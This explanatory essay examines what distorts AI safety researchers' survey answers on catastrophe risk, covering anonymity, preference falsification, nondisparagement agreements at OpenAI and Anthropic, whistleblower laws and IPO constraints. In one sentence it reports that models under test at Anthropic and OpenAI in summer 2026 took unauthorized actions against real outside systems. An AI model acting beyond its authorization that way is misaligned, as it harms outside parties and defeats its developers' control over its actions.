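# Candor, Anonymity and Strategic Answers in Surveys of AI Safety Researchers

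## What candor means in a survey of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Survey organizers ask them when AI will match human abilities, whether companies are taking enough care, and how likely a disaster is. The best-known question is about p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

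Anyone who runs or reads such a survey has to ask what might lead a researcher at an AI company to give a probability of catastrophe different from the one she holds. Some researchers evidently feel free to give a high number in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that he was backing up a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. Nolan compared the figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question specified loss of control over AI. We can't tell from Hubinger's post how many of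 his colleagues hold similar or much lower estimates but don't say so.

Candor means reporting the view one holds, as strongly as one holds it. It is separate from accuracy. A researcher who believes the risk is 1 percent and writes "1" is candid, even if the true risk is far higher.

### Who the researchers are and who pays them

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 600 full-time technical staff and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

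Among the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff in the 2025 count, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and readers objected that they were too low; one put DeepMind's team above 40. Even if the four companies employed three times as many, about two thirds of technical safety researchers would still work elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute had about 50. Among nonprofits, METR had 31, FAR.AI 15 and Redwood Research 10, and many of the remaining researchers worked in university groups. Most respondents to a survey of "AI safety researchers" can therefore be people who own no shares in an AI company and depend on grants.

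A few donors supply most of those grants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $409 million in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Manifund also expects about $250 million for 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accounts for $64 million. Jaan Tallinn long financed SFF alone, but Moskovitz supplied nearly half of its main 2026 round, so two of the field's big funders now share a donor. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI may depend on both funders, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and SFF among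 its principal supporters, along with Schmidt Sciences.

### Four things that can happen to a private view

Ruth, an invented respondent, works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) at a frontier AI company. She privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She receives a survey invitation by email.

A researcher whose honest answer to a question is 20 may report it. She may misstate it, writing 8 because she worries that a manager could recognize her answers, or 50 because she wants the result to alarm people. She may withhold it by skipping only that question. Or she may not take the survey at all, because she deletes the invitation or the organizers never had her address.

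To see how each choice affects the result, suppose the organizers also invite four of her colleagues, who candidly answer 2, 5, 10 and 40 percent.

| What Ruth does | Answers collected (%) | Median | Mean | Trace left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 20 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 10 | 15.4 | None |
| Shades down to 8 | 2, 5, 8, 10, 40 | 8 | 13.0 | None |
| Shades up to 50 | 2, 5, 10, 40, 50 | 10 | 21.4 | None |
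| Skips the question | 2, 5, 10, 40 | 7.5 | 14.3 | A blank |
| Never enters | 2, 5, 10, 40 | 7.5 | 14.3 | A missing respondent, if the organizers kept a list |

Changing an answer moves the median only if the answer crosses the middle of the group. Ruth's candid answer is already above the median, so if she exaggerates, the median stays the same and the mean rises by six points. If she understates, her answer crosses the middle and the median falls. If she doesn't answer, the median falls further, even though she hasn't lied. Nobody could tell from the spreadsheet which answers were candid.

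A skipped question is at least visible in the data, but it is easy to misread. In *Designing Survey Questionnaires*, Lipinski, Rogger and Schuster examined skipped questions in surveys of public servants in Guatemala, Romania and the United States. The most consistent predictor of a skip was that the question concerned matters outside the respondent's own experience. They found only limited evidence that sensitive questions drew more skips. Ruth's blank may therefore mean that she has never worked out a number. The finding may not carry over fully, since a question about whether one's employer could help end the world is more sensitive than most questions put to civil servants. Organizers can reduce the ambiguity by offering "I have no estimate" and "I prefer not to say" as separate answers.

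People who don't answer a survey are the hardest to account for, because their absence can bias the result in either direction. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes a survey from the early 2010s, quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's refusal: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Dreyfus considered talk of imminent superintelligence misguided, and the organizers worried that other skeptics had stayed away too. They picked 28 people who had not answered and pressed them by personal email. The three who replied all expected human-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average, the opposite of what the organizers had feared, but three replies are too few to be strong evidence.

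More recent surveys have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that people who volunteer for AI risk surveys may be more worried than their peers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI and through its researchers' own networks, and had too few industry researchers relative to their influence. Someone in Ruth's position is especially likely to be missing from such a sample.

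### Protection, approval and effect

A survey is anonymous if nobody, including the people running it, can link an answer to a person. In a confidential survey, the organizers can make that link but promise not to reveal it. For example, Rob Bensinger removed respondents' names before publishing the data from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Confidentiality therefore requires respondents to trust the organizers' discretion and security. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* cites earlier work in which people who felt less identifiable revealed more about themselves, so respondents' beliefs about their protection matter as well as the protection itself.

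Social desirability bias is the shift in answers towards what respondents think others approve of. Krumpal's review, *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (2011), describes people underreporting what others disapprove of and overreporting what others admire. Tourangeau and Yan's *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007) concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. If so, organizers should be able to reduce it by designing the survey better.

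Strategic responding means choosing an answer for its effect rather than its truth. People may do it even when they don't fear anyone's disapproval. Anonymity can free Ruth from fear of her manager, but she can still choose her answer to move the published average. Anonymity also makes this safer, since nobody can ask her to defend her answer.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that surveys staff at frontier AI companies, tells respondents that it does not compare or rank companies, so slanted answers will neither help nor hurt their employer. This gives respondents less reason to make their employer look better or worse. But AIWI also plans to publish a report and works with regulators on employee protections, so a respondent who wants stronger protections still has a reason to describe conditions as worse than they are.

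The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a view other than one's private view because of social pressure. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as what a person would express "in the absence of social pressures." In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), Kuran distinguished preference falsification from self-censorship, in which a person stays quiet. Someone who falsifies a preference may argue for the side she privately opposes. He recalled an economics department whose members told one another in private that they doubted a hiring plan, but nobody raised those doubts in the department meeting.

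A p(doom) is a belief, not a preference, but the two are hard to separate. If Ruth wants her company to slow down and needs to hide it, she also has to hide her 20 percent p(doom), which explains why. Kuran's account includes this kind of disguise, where people hide the information on which a preference rests. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* summarizes research by Luca Braghieri in which concern for social image made public political statements up to 50 percent less informative. That figure is for political opinions, so it is not a suitable correction factor for AI researchers' answers.

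### Two directions of distortion

The more familiar worry is that researchers understate their concern to protect their job or company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers why AI company employees might withhold or alter what they tell an outside reviewer. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or peers, doubt that speaking up would change anything, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The argument is a prediction about AI companies, based largely on studies of other industries.

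Homewood and colleagues add that shared rewards, such as a rise in a company's market value, can lead a group to be dishonest together. That motive has become stronger. Nolan reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own. OpenAI has also used pay to restrict speech directly. According to The Information, until a public outcry in 2024, departing staff could keep their vested equity only if they promised not to criticize the company.

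Researchers outside the companies also depend on whoever funds them. According to Manifund's bulletin, SFF publicly withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Other grantees now know that a funder may act on what they say, although this case involved public remarks rather than survey answers.

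Social pressure can also lead people to give higher risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at a Harvard talk whose speaker argued that AI threatens human existence. Attendees answered the same questions before and after the talk, and the paper notes that some may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates the second time, which anonymous polling reduces but does not eliminate. An AI safety team could put similar pressure on its members every working day. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," in a post that Nolan quotes. If he is right, a junior researcher who privately thinks the risk is 1 percent would disagree with her bosses.

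Researchers can also overstate the risk for strategic reasons. One who wants regulation may answer 50 percent despite believing the risk is lower, because a frightening average is more persuasive to legislators. Someone whose career is reducing the risk also has a reason not to call it small.

A reader can't tell from an employer's name which way to correct an answer. Ruth may write 8 if she pictures an investor reading the results and 30 if she pictures the colleagues she has lunch with. Kuran describes a complete reversal in the direction of such pressure in East Germany. Before the Berlin Wall fell, almost nobody would admit to opposing the regime, and afterwards very few would admit to having sincerely supported it.

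### Uncertainty, deference and changes of mind

Survey answers vary for ordinary reasons. An answer is distorted if the respondent would give a different number when certain that nobody could trace it to her and that it would have no consequences.

An uncertain answer can still be candid. Ruth might say 15 percent on Monday and 25 on Friday because she has no firm estimate, and many of Bensinger's respondents called their own probabilities uncertain or unstable. This variation tends to average out across a large group, but a pressure that pushes everyone the same way does not. In practice the two mix. A person who could honestly defend anything from 5 to 30 percent can say 5 in front of her employer and feel that she hasn't lied. Asking for a range as well as a single number makes this easier to notice.

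An answer that defers to colleagues is also candid if the respondent believes it. Suppose Ruth's own reasoning leads her to an estimate of 5 percent, but people she considers better informed say 30, and she settles on 20. If she would write 20 in complete secrecy, then 20 is her view. Deference still makes the survey less informative, because fifty researchers who defer to the same five people supply much less evidence than fifty who worked out their answers separately. Organizers can ask respondents for both the estimate they reached alone and the one they hold after taking their colleagues' views into account.

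A change of mind can look like distortion when a reader compares answers from different dates. In the summer of 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions against real outside systems, and Nolan reported that the incidents alarmed many researchers inside the companies. A researcher whose answer rose from 10 percent that spring to 20 percent in September may have learned something in between. A reader would need evidence of what she privately believed in the spring to call her first answer falsified.

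The hardest case is a researcher who has talked herself into a comfortable belief. After years of holding company shares, she may sincerely think the risk is 2 percent and report that figure. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* distinguishes this kind of self-deception from deliberate impression management. Impression management changed depending on whether people answered publicly or anonymously, but self-deception did not. Her answer is candid under the definition used here, and promising her anonymity will not change it.

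## Establishing what respondents are legally free to say

A researcher may have signed a contract that restricts whom she can tell what she thinks. Anyone judging answers from current or former AI company staff needs to know which contracts the companies used, which they have withdrawn, and where the law overrides them.

A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize a company, even using only public information, while a nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal its private information, even if that information is flattering. Companies routinely ask new staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. The nondisparagement agreements that caused trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly came with exit paperwork.

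### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned." Other former staff were just as quiet. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed the silence to an agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees, which forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper reported was likely worth millions of dollars.

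The leaked documents show how hard OpenAI pushed former employees to sign. Piper's second article for Vox described a rule that gave them 60 days to sign or lose their vested stake. In two cases the offer expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. One man declined the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him papers in which it threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can sell their shares, unless he signed. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken his shares, but he might never have been able to sell them.

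Most people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and said publicly that this had cost him what would probably have become a huge sum. OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, but he and everyone else had to decide whether to sign without knowing if the company would carry out its threat.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the first article and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then found Kwon's signature on a termination letter that spelled out the 60-day condition, and Altman's signature on the 2023 incorporation documents that allowed the company to take equity back.

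OpenAI told Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, that it would never take away vested equity, and that it was releasing former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Piper later wrote that this exception covered Sutskever and probably the people who left OpenAI to lead Anthropic. If she is right, Anthropic's founders may give polite answers to survey questions about OpenAI's safety practices because of their contracts.

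The release left other matters unresolved. At the time of Piper's second article, OpenAI had not promised to let critics take part in every future share sale. In emails, OpenAI told some former staff that it was releasing them from the nondisparagement terms, but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, who led research at the evaluation nonprofit METR, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, which made the legal effect of an email unclear.

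Many former OpenAI employees have since acted as though they are free to speak. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025).

### Anthropic's concealed agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise. He said he knew this from private information, but knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity.

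Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied for the company that it had never tied nondisparagement agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had begun removing them on June 1, 2024, that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that the company would not enforce these agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

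McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka called this false, saying the agreements he had seen explicitly required secrecy. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who spent six months at Anthropic and left in mid-2022, confirmed that he had signed one. The text he posted supports Habryka, since it required both sides to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. Anthropic later said it was not denying that it had offered such agreements.

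Nanda's case was much milder than the ones at OpenAI. He was paid cash to sign, had no equity to lose, and had an independent lawyer whom Anthropic paid for. He didn't contest the secrecy clause, but someone else apparently did. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic rejected at least one attempt to push back. In Anthropic's defense, one startup founder replied to Habryka that both severance templates he had received from advisers contained the same two clauses. An employee who turns down severance loses a payment she hasn't yet earned, which is a much weaker threat than losing years of pay.

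Anthropic released Nanda from the clause when he asked, and he then said he had nothing very disparaging to say. He liked the company on the whole and had recommended its safety jobs to friends. His main criticism was that Anthropic was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and so worsen the race between companies. Anyone who had known of the clause and assumed he was hiding something damning would have been wrong. When a clause bars people from criticizing a company, their silence doesn't show whether they have criticisms.

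Anthropic later wrote a narrower rule into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that any nondisparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so an organizer should read the version in force when the survey goes out. The promise is also limited to safety, so a former employee who thinks Anthropic treats its staff badly might still hesitate to say so.

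### What silence reveals about who is gagged

People under a secret agreement can't identify themselves, which is a problem for anyone compiling a list of respondents. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a LessWrong post from May 2024, proposed a way around this based on the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website stating that the government has never ordered it to hand over customer data. If such an order arrives, the company may be forbidden to mention it, but it can take the notice down. The post invited former OpenAI staff who were free of the agreement to say so, which would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were bound by it.

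The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. The possible signers included people in sensitive jobs, such as Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The post argued that the public could hardly trust evaluations of AI companies by people who were legally barred from criticizing one of them.

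Several people replied that they had never signed the agreement, including Geoffrey Irving of the British institute and Chris Painter of METR. The post also listed Evan Hubinger, whose public estimate of extinction risk opened this discussion, as free of it. Each reply was good evidence about the person who made it, but its value as evidence about everyone else depended on how many people free of the agreement would bother to reply.

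Silence is strong evidence that someone is still bound by the agreement only if nearly everyone who has been released says so. Suppose 500 people signed and OpenAI has released 450 of them. If 4 percent of those released announce it, 18 people speak and 482 stay silent, including the 50 who are still bound. A silent person then has a 10.4 percent chance of being bound, barely above the 10 percent rate among all signers. If 90 percent of those released announced it, only 95 people would be silent, and the chance would be 53 percent.

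Piper commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the overwhelming majority of people who received an email releasing them from their non-disparagement agreements had made no immediate public comment. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier had all since told her that OpenAI had released them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to write to the company but could reliably get a release. Piper's contacts were not a random sample, but they had little reason to mislead her.

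Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under the agreement, suggested that most people kept quiet because they didn't want to criticize a former employer or attach their names to a controversy, and that some still worried about other forms of retaliation. Another former employee said OpenAI had freed him to criticize the company, but he believed he was still forbidden to admit that the agreement had existed, so he couldn't announce that he was free of it. He spoke up only after asking the company for permission.

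Hilton also thought the post had misread a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships. The post took the clause to cover anything that might lower the company's value, including a regulator's ordinary work, while Hilton read it as a ban on stealing those relationships. The post's defenders replied that officials in trusted positions had a stronger reason than most people to clarify their status, and that outsiders can't inspect someone's motives. That is a good argument for requiring officials to disclose such agreements, but it doesn't show that the officials who stayed silent were still bound by them, and Piper's evidence suggests that most were not.

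A safer option is for the survey organizer to ask each former employee privately whether anything limits what they may say, and to draw no conclusion from a blank answer.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and what companies adopted

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's fuller statement, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal conduct. Many of the risks that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

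1. Make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Support open criticism, including public criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

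Six of the letter's thirteen signers were anonymous. They were all four of the signers who still worked at OpenAI and two who had left. The only named signer then employed at a frontier AI company was Nanda, who had moved to Google DeepMind. OpenAI had withdrawn its exit agreement, but this had done little for staff who still worked there, because the agreement applied to departing employees. Current staff were still bound by confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs, and the letter mentions a reasonable fear of retaliation.

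Companies have gone furthest on the first principle. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard papers, and Anthropic promised not to use its own against safety concerns. On the second, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic set up a channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An Anthropic employee explained in 2024 that an outside firm ran the platform, that people could use it after leaving, and that reports went to the responsible scaling officer or, if the reporter preferred, to the board. He conceded that the company could do little to hide the identity of someone who reported a fact that only one person knew. The letter had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent body, which an internal channel doesn't provide.

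A survey organizer can quote a published policy in the invitation. The policies described here do not include the fourth principle, which would protect someone who goes public with confidential material as a last resort. Barnes supported the letter's general approach and wanted to go further with an idea of Christiano's, which would amount to a small permanent survey on a company's website. The company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at some level of capability, and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions for everyone to read.

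### Where the law overrides a contract

Whistleblower laws can make parts of these contracts unenforceable, but usually only for certain kinds of reports made to certain kinds of recipients, which rarely include survey organizers.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the most directly relevant law. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from disclosing what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal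 reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who files a report.

SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer in another department who notices the same danger. It applies only to disclosures made to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The law may protect Ruth, the invented interpretability researcher, if she tells the attorney general that her company ignored a dangerous test result, but it probably doesn't protect her if she reports this in a survey.

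Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The European Commission's AI Office had opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive covers more people than SB 53, since it includes former workers, contractors and shareholders as well as employees, and nobody can sign away its protections. It protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger. A researcher who gives a p(doom) in a survey isn't reporting a breach. A researcher in San Francisco would also have to work out whether a European rule could help her in a dispute with an American employer.

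The United States has no federal law written for AI employees, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell a regulator, Congress or a supervisor about a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The second category would address the letter's complaint about risks that are legal. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, so anyone planning a survey for 2027 will need to check whether it has passed or been reintroduced.

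An older federal rule, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), already limits these contracts. It forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had violated the rule. Nanda's British agreement similarly exempted disclosures protected by UK employment law and reports to regulators and police. These provisions protect reports to authorities but do not cover answers to a questionnaire.

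### Limits from Anthropic's share offering

Securities law can also restrict speech. When Anthropic filed its draft registration statement in June 2026, it worded the public notice to fit an SEC rule on what a company may say at that stage. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company made its filing public on October 26. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that its shares began trading on November 19.

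While an offering is pending, US law restricts communications outside the official prospectus that could stir up demand for the shares. This restriction, known as the quiet period, customarily continues for 25 days after a newly listed company's offering, which in Anthropic's case means until about the middle of December 2026. It applies to the company and people acting for it, and is meant to prevent hype. A named researcher who predicts that the next model will do most office work by 2028 comes closer to promoting the stock than an anonymous one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. The quiet period may therefore constrain optimistic answers about capabilities more than pessimistic answers about risk.

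Hubinger's September post, written under his own name while the registration was pending, is some evidence that Anthropic staff could still speak about risk. The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out that if the prospectus underplayed the danger, a serving research lead would be on record contradicting it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the finished filing, concludes that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger considerably. Shareholders can sue over a misleading registration statement. If a published survey reported a median risk estimate of 20 percent among Anthropic's staff, it could interest shareholders' lawyers, and therefore Anthropic's lawyers too.

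The filing also warned investors that "statements by our executives" had drawn criticism from influential politicians. That passage describes a business risk and sets no rule for researchers. Employees will be thinking of their company's internal communications policy, which may be stricter than the law. An organizer surveying staff near a share offering should first ask a few of them what they have heard from the legal department. The same question will arise at OpenAI if it goes ahead with a listing.

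Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its staff also have to consider insider trading law. An employee who mentions in a comment box that an unreleased model has failed a major safety test may be passing on information that would move the share price. Organizers should ask respondents to leave out such details, and should decide before the survey opens how to handle any they receive.

### Could an anonymous answer breach a contract?

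In most cases, giving only a probability could not breach a respondent's contract. The risk grows as questions move from AI in general to a particular company, and from opinion to things the respondent has seen at work. The table gives a rough guide for someone in Ruth's position, but a lawyer would need to see her contract to give a firm answer.

| Question | Could a critical answer count as disparagement? | Could it reveal confidential information? |
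|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Very unlikely, since it concerns no particular company | Very unlikely |
| How much do you trust your company's leaders on safety? | Possibly | Unlikely, if she only picks a score |
| Are your company's safety tests adequate? | Possibly | Possibly, if she is judging unpublished tests |
| What do your colleagues think the risk is? | Unlikely | Possibly, if she relies on internal discussions |
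| Describe a safety problem you have seen at work. | Likely | Likely |

Whether respondents are free to criticize a company in a survey can depend on the wording of their non-disparagement clause. OpenAI's old agreement covered derogatory statements to "any third party," which would include a survey organizer, but only if the speaker made them "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." One score in an anonymous average hardly fits that description. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic covered "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the company or its directors, officers or employees, with no such condition, so it is less clear whether that agreement would permit a low score for the leadership.

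Answering the question about colleagues may breach confidentiality. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, defined confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as any nonpublic information about a company, including its internal discussions. By that definition, "most of my team is above 20 percent" discloses confidential information even though it contains no technical secret. Barnes likewise considered confidentiality a tighter restriction than nondisparagement. Confidentiality already bars employees from sharing criticism based on inside information, so a nondisparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information.

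Anonymity lowers the chance that a company will discover a breach, but some people also care about whether they have committed one. Barnes recalled that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. If the agreement influenced her at all, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. A respondent like her may hold back even in a perfectly anonymous survey.

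Respondents often won't know what they are legally free to say. Barnes assumed when she signed that the clause couldn't cover true or reasonable criticism, and lawyers later told her the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Hilton thought some of his former colleagues might not have noticed the clause. Before Piper's articles, many OpenAI employees didn't know they would be asked to sign the agreement when they left. Some people therefore withhold answers they are free to give, and others breach their contracts by answering.

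Survey organizers can ask respondents whether anything would prevent them from fully answering questions about a named company, with "I prefer not to say" as an option. This is better than asking whether they have signed a secret nondisparagement agreement, because a truthful "yes" might itself break the agreement. Organizers can also put general questions about AI risk in a separate block that mentions no employer, and tell respondents to rely on public information. If they publish the questionnaire in advance, respondents can show it to their own lawyers instead of asking their employer's legal department and revealing that they plan to take part.

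## Identifying the pressures that no contract records

A lawyer can tell Ruth what her contract forbids, but not how her manager, a future funder or her friends would react to her answer. She would still worry about their reactions if AI companies withdrew every agreement described above.

### What employees can lose

Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years. Someone who leaves or is fired normally loses the unvested shares, even without a special exit agreement. Suppose Ruth's company promised her $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, and she has worked there for 18 months. She still has $2.5 million to lose. If she thinks a candid survey answer has a one in a thousand chance of getting her fired, it has an expected cost of $2,500. Her answer will barely change the published result, so she has little reason to take that risk.

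Money gives Ruth a reason to please whoever controls her job, but it doesn't determine which answer would please them. At a company whose leaders openly discuss catastrophe, a p(doom) of 20 percent may not surprise anyone. A low rating for the company's own safety testing is more likely to annoy her manager. Equity therefore probably distorts answers about the employer more than answers about AI in general.

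A manager can also pass Ruth over for promotion, or stop inviting her to meetings about unreleased models, without giving a reason. Losing that access would hurt her research as well as her career. Researchers outside the companies need access too. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused safety researchers of lying to keep their ties with AI companies in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Leahy and Alfour want the world to stop developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. They said they had talked to many people who hid their views, but named very few.

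Loyalty can keep people quiet even when nobody threatens them. In a follow-up essay, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour pointed out that an employee's honesty can get her colleagues or managers into trouble. Homewood and colleagues describe a "code of silence," in which staff agree, sometimes without saying so, to keep compliance problems to themselves. They also worry that if a review shows a company knew about a possible harm and did little about it, that could help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. An employee who reports the problem may feel she is giving evidence to people who want to sue her team.

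Homewood and colleagues also note that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. An outside survey could benefit in the same way. Homewood and colleagues recommend interviews that staff can believe are anonymous and want managers to explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover.

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, sought endorsements for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares (2025) reports in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Some may have feared their employers, but others may have disagreed with the book or lacked the time to read it.

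### Whether alarm is good for business

Many skeptics suspect that AI company staff exaggerate the danger because alarm helps their employer. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, which attracts investors. Alarm may also lead to regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. Soares quotes J. D. Vance, now the US vice president, arguing that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have." If the skeptics are right, a shareholder like Ruth has a reason to answer 50 percent.

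The companies' documents fit this theory badly. Businesses going public usually list every risk they can think of, yet Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus played down existential risk. In *AI #161 Part 2* (2026), he similarly complained that when Sam Altman announced plans for OpenAI's foundation, Altman wrote in general terms about the challenges AI would bring and didn't mention that it might kill everyone. Companies that believed alarm raised their valuation would probably use it more when they talk about money.

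Some of the most worried people also have no product to sell. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he had believed since 2010, from his own reasoning, that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. OpenAI was founded five years after he reached that view. He has worked as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic.

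Leahy and Alfour reverse the skeptics' accusation, alleging that many leaders of AI companies say in private that progress should stop but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race. This is weak evidence because outsiders can't easily check what executives say in private, but it shows that people who deal with the companies disagree even about whether the leaders overstate or understate their concern.

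The marketing theory is more plausible when an executive warns of extinction and also implies that his own company is the one to trust. The heads of the leading companies all signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that called extinction risk from AI a global priority. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, strongly implied that the company had the problem covered. Greenblatt disagreed, and expected that many Anthropic employees working on alignment, safety and security did too.

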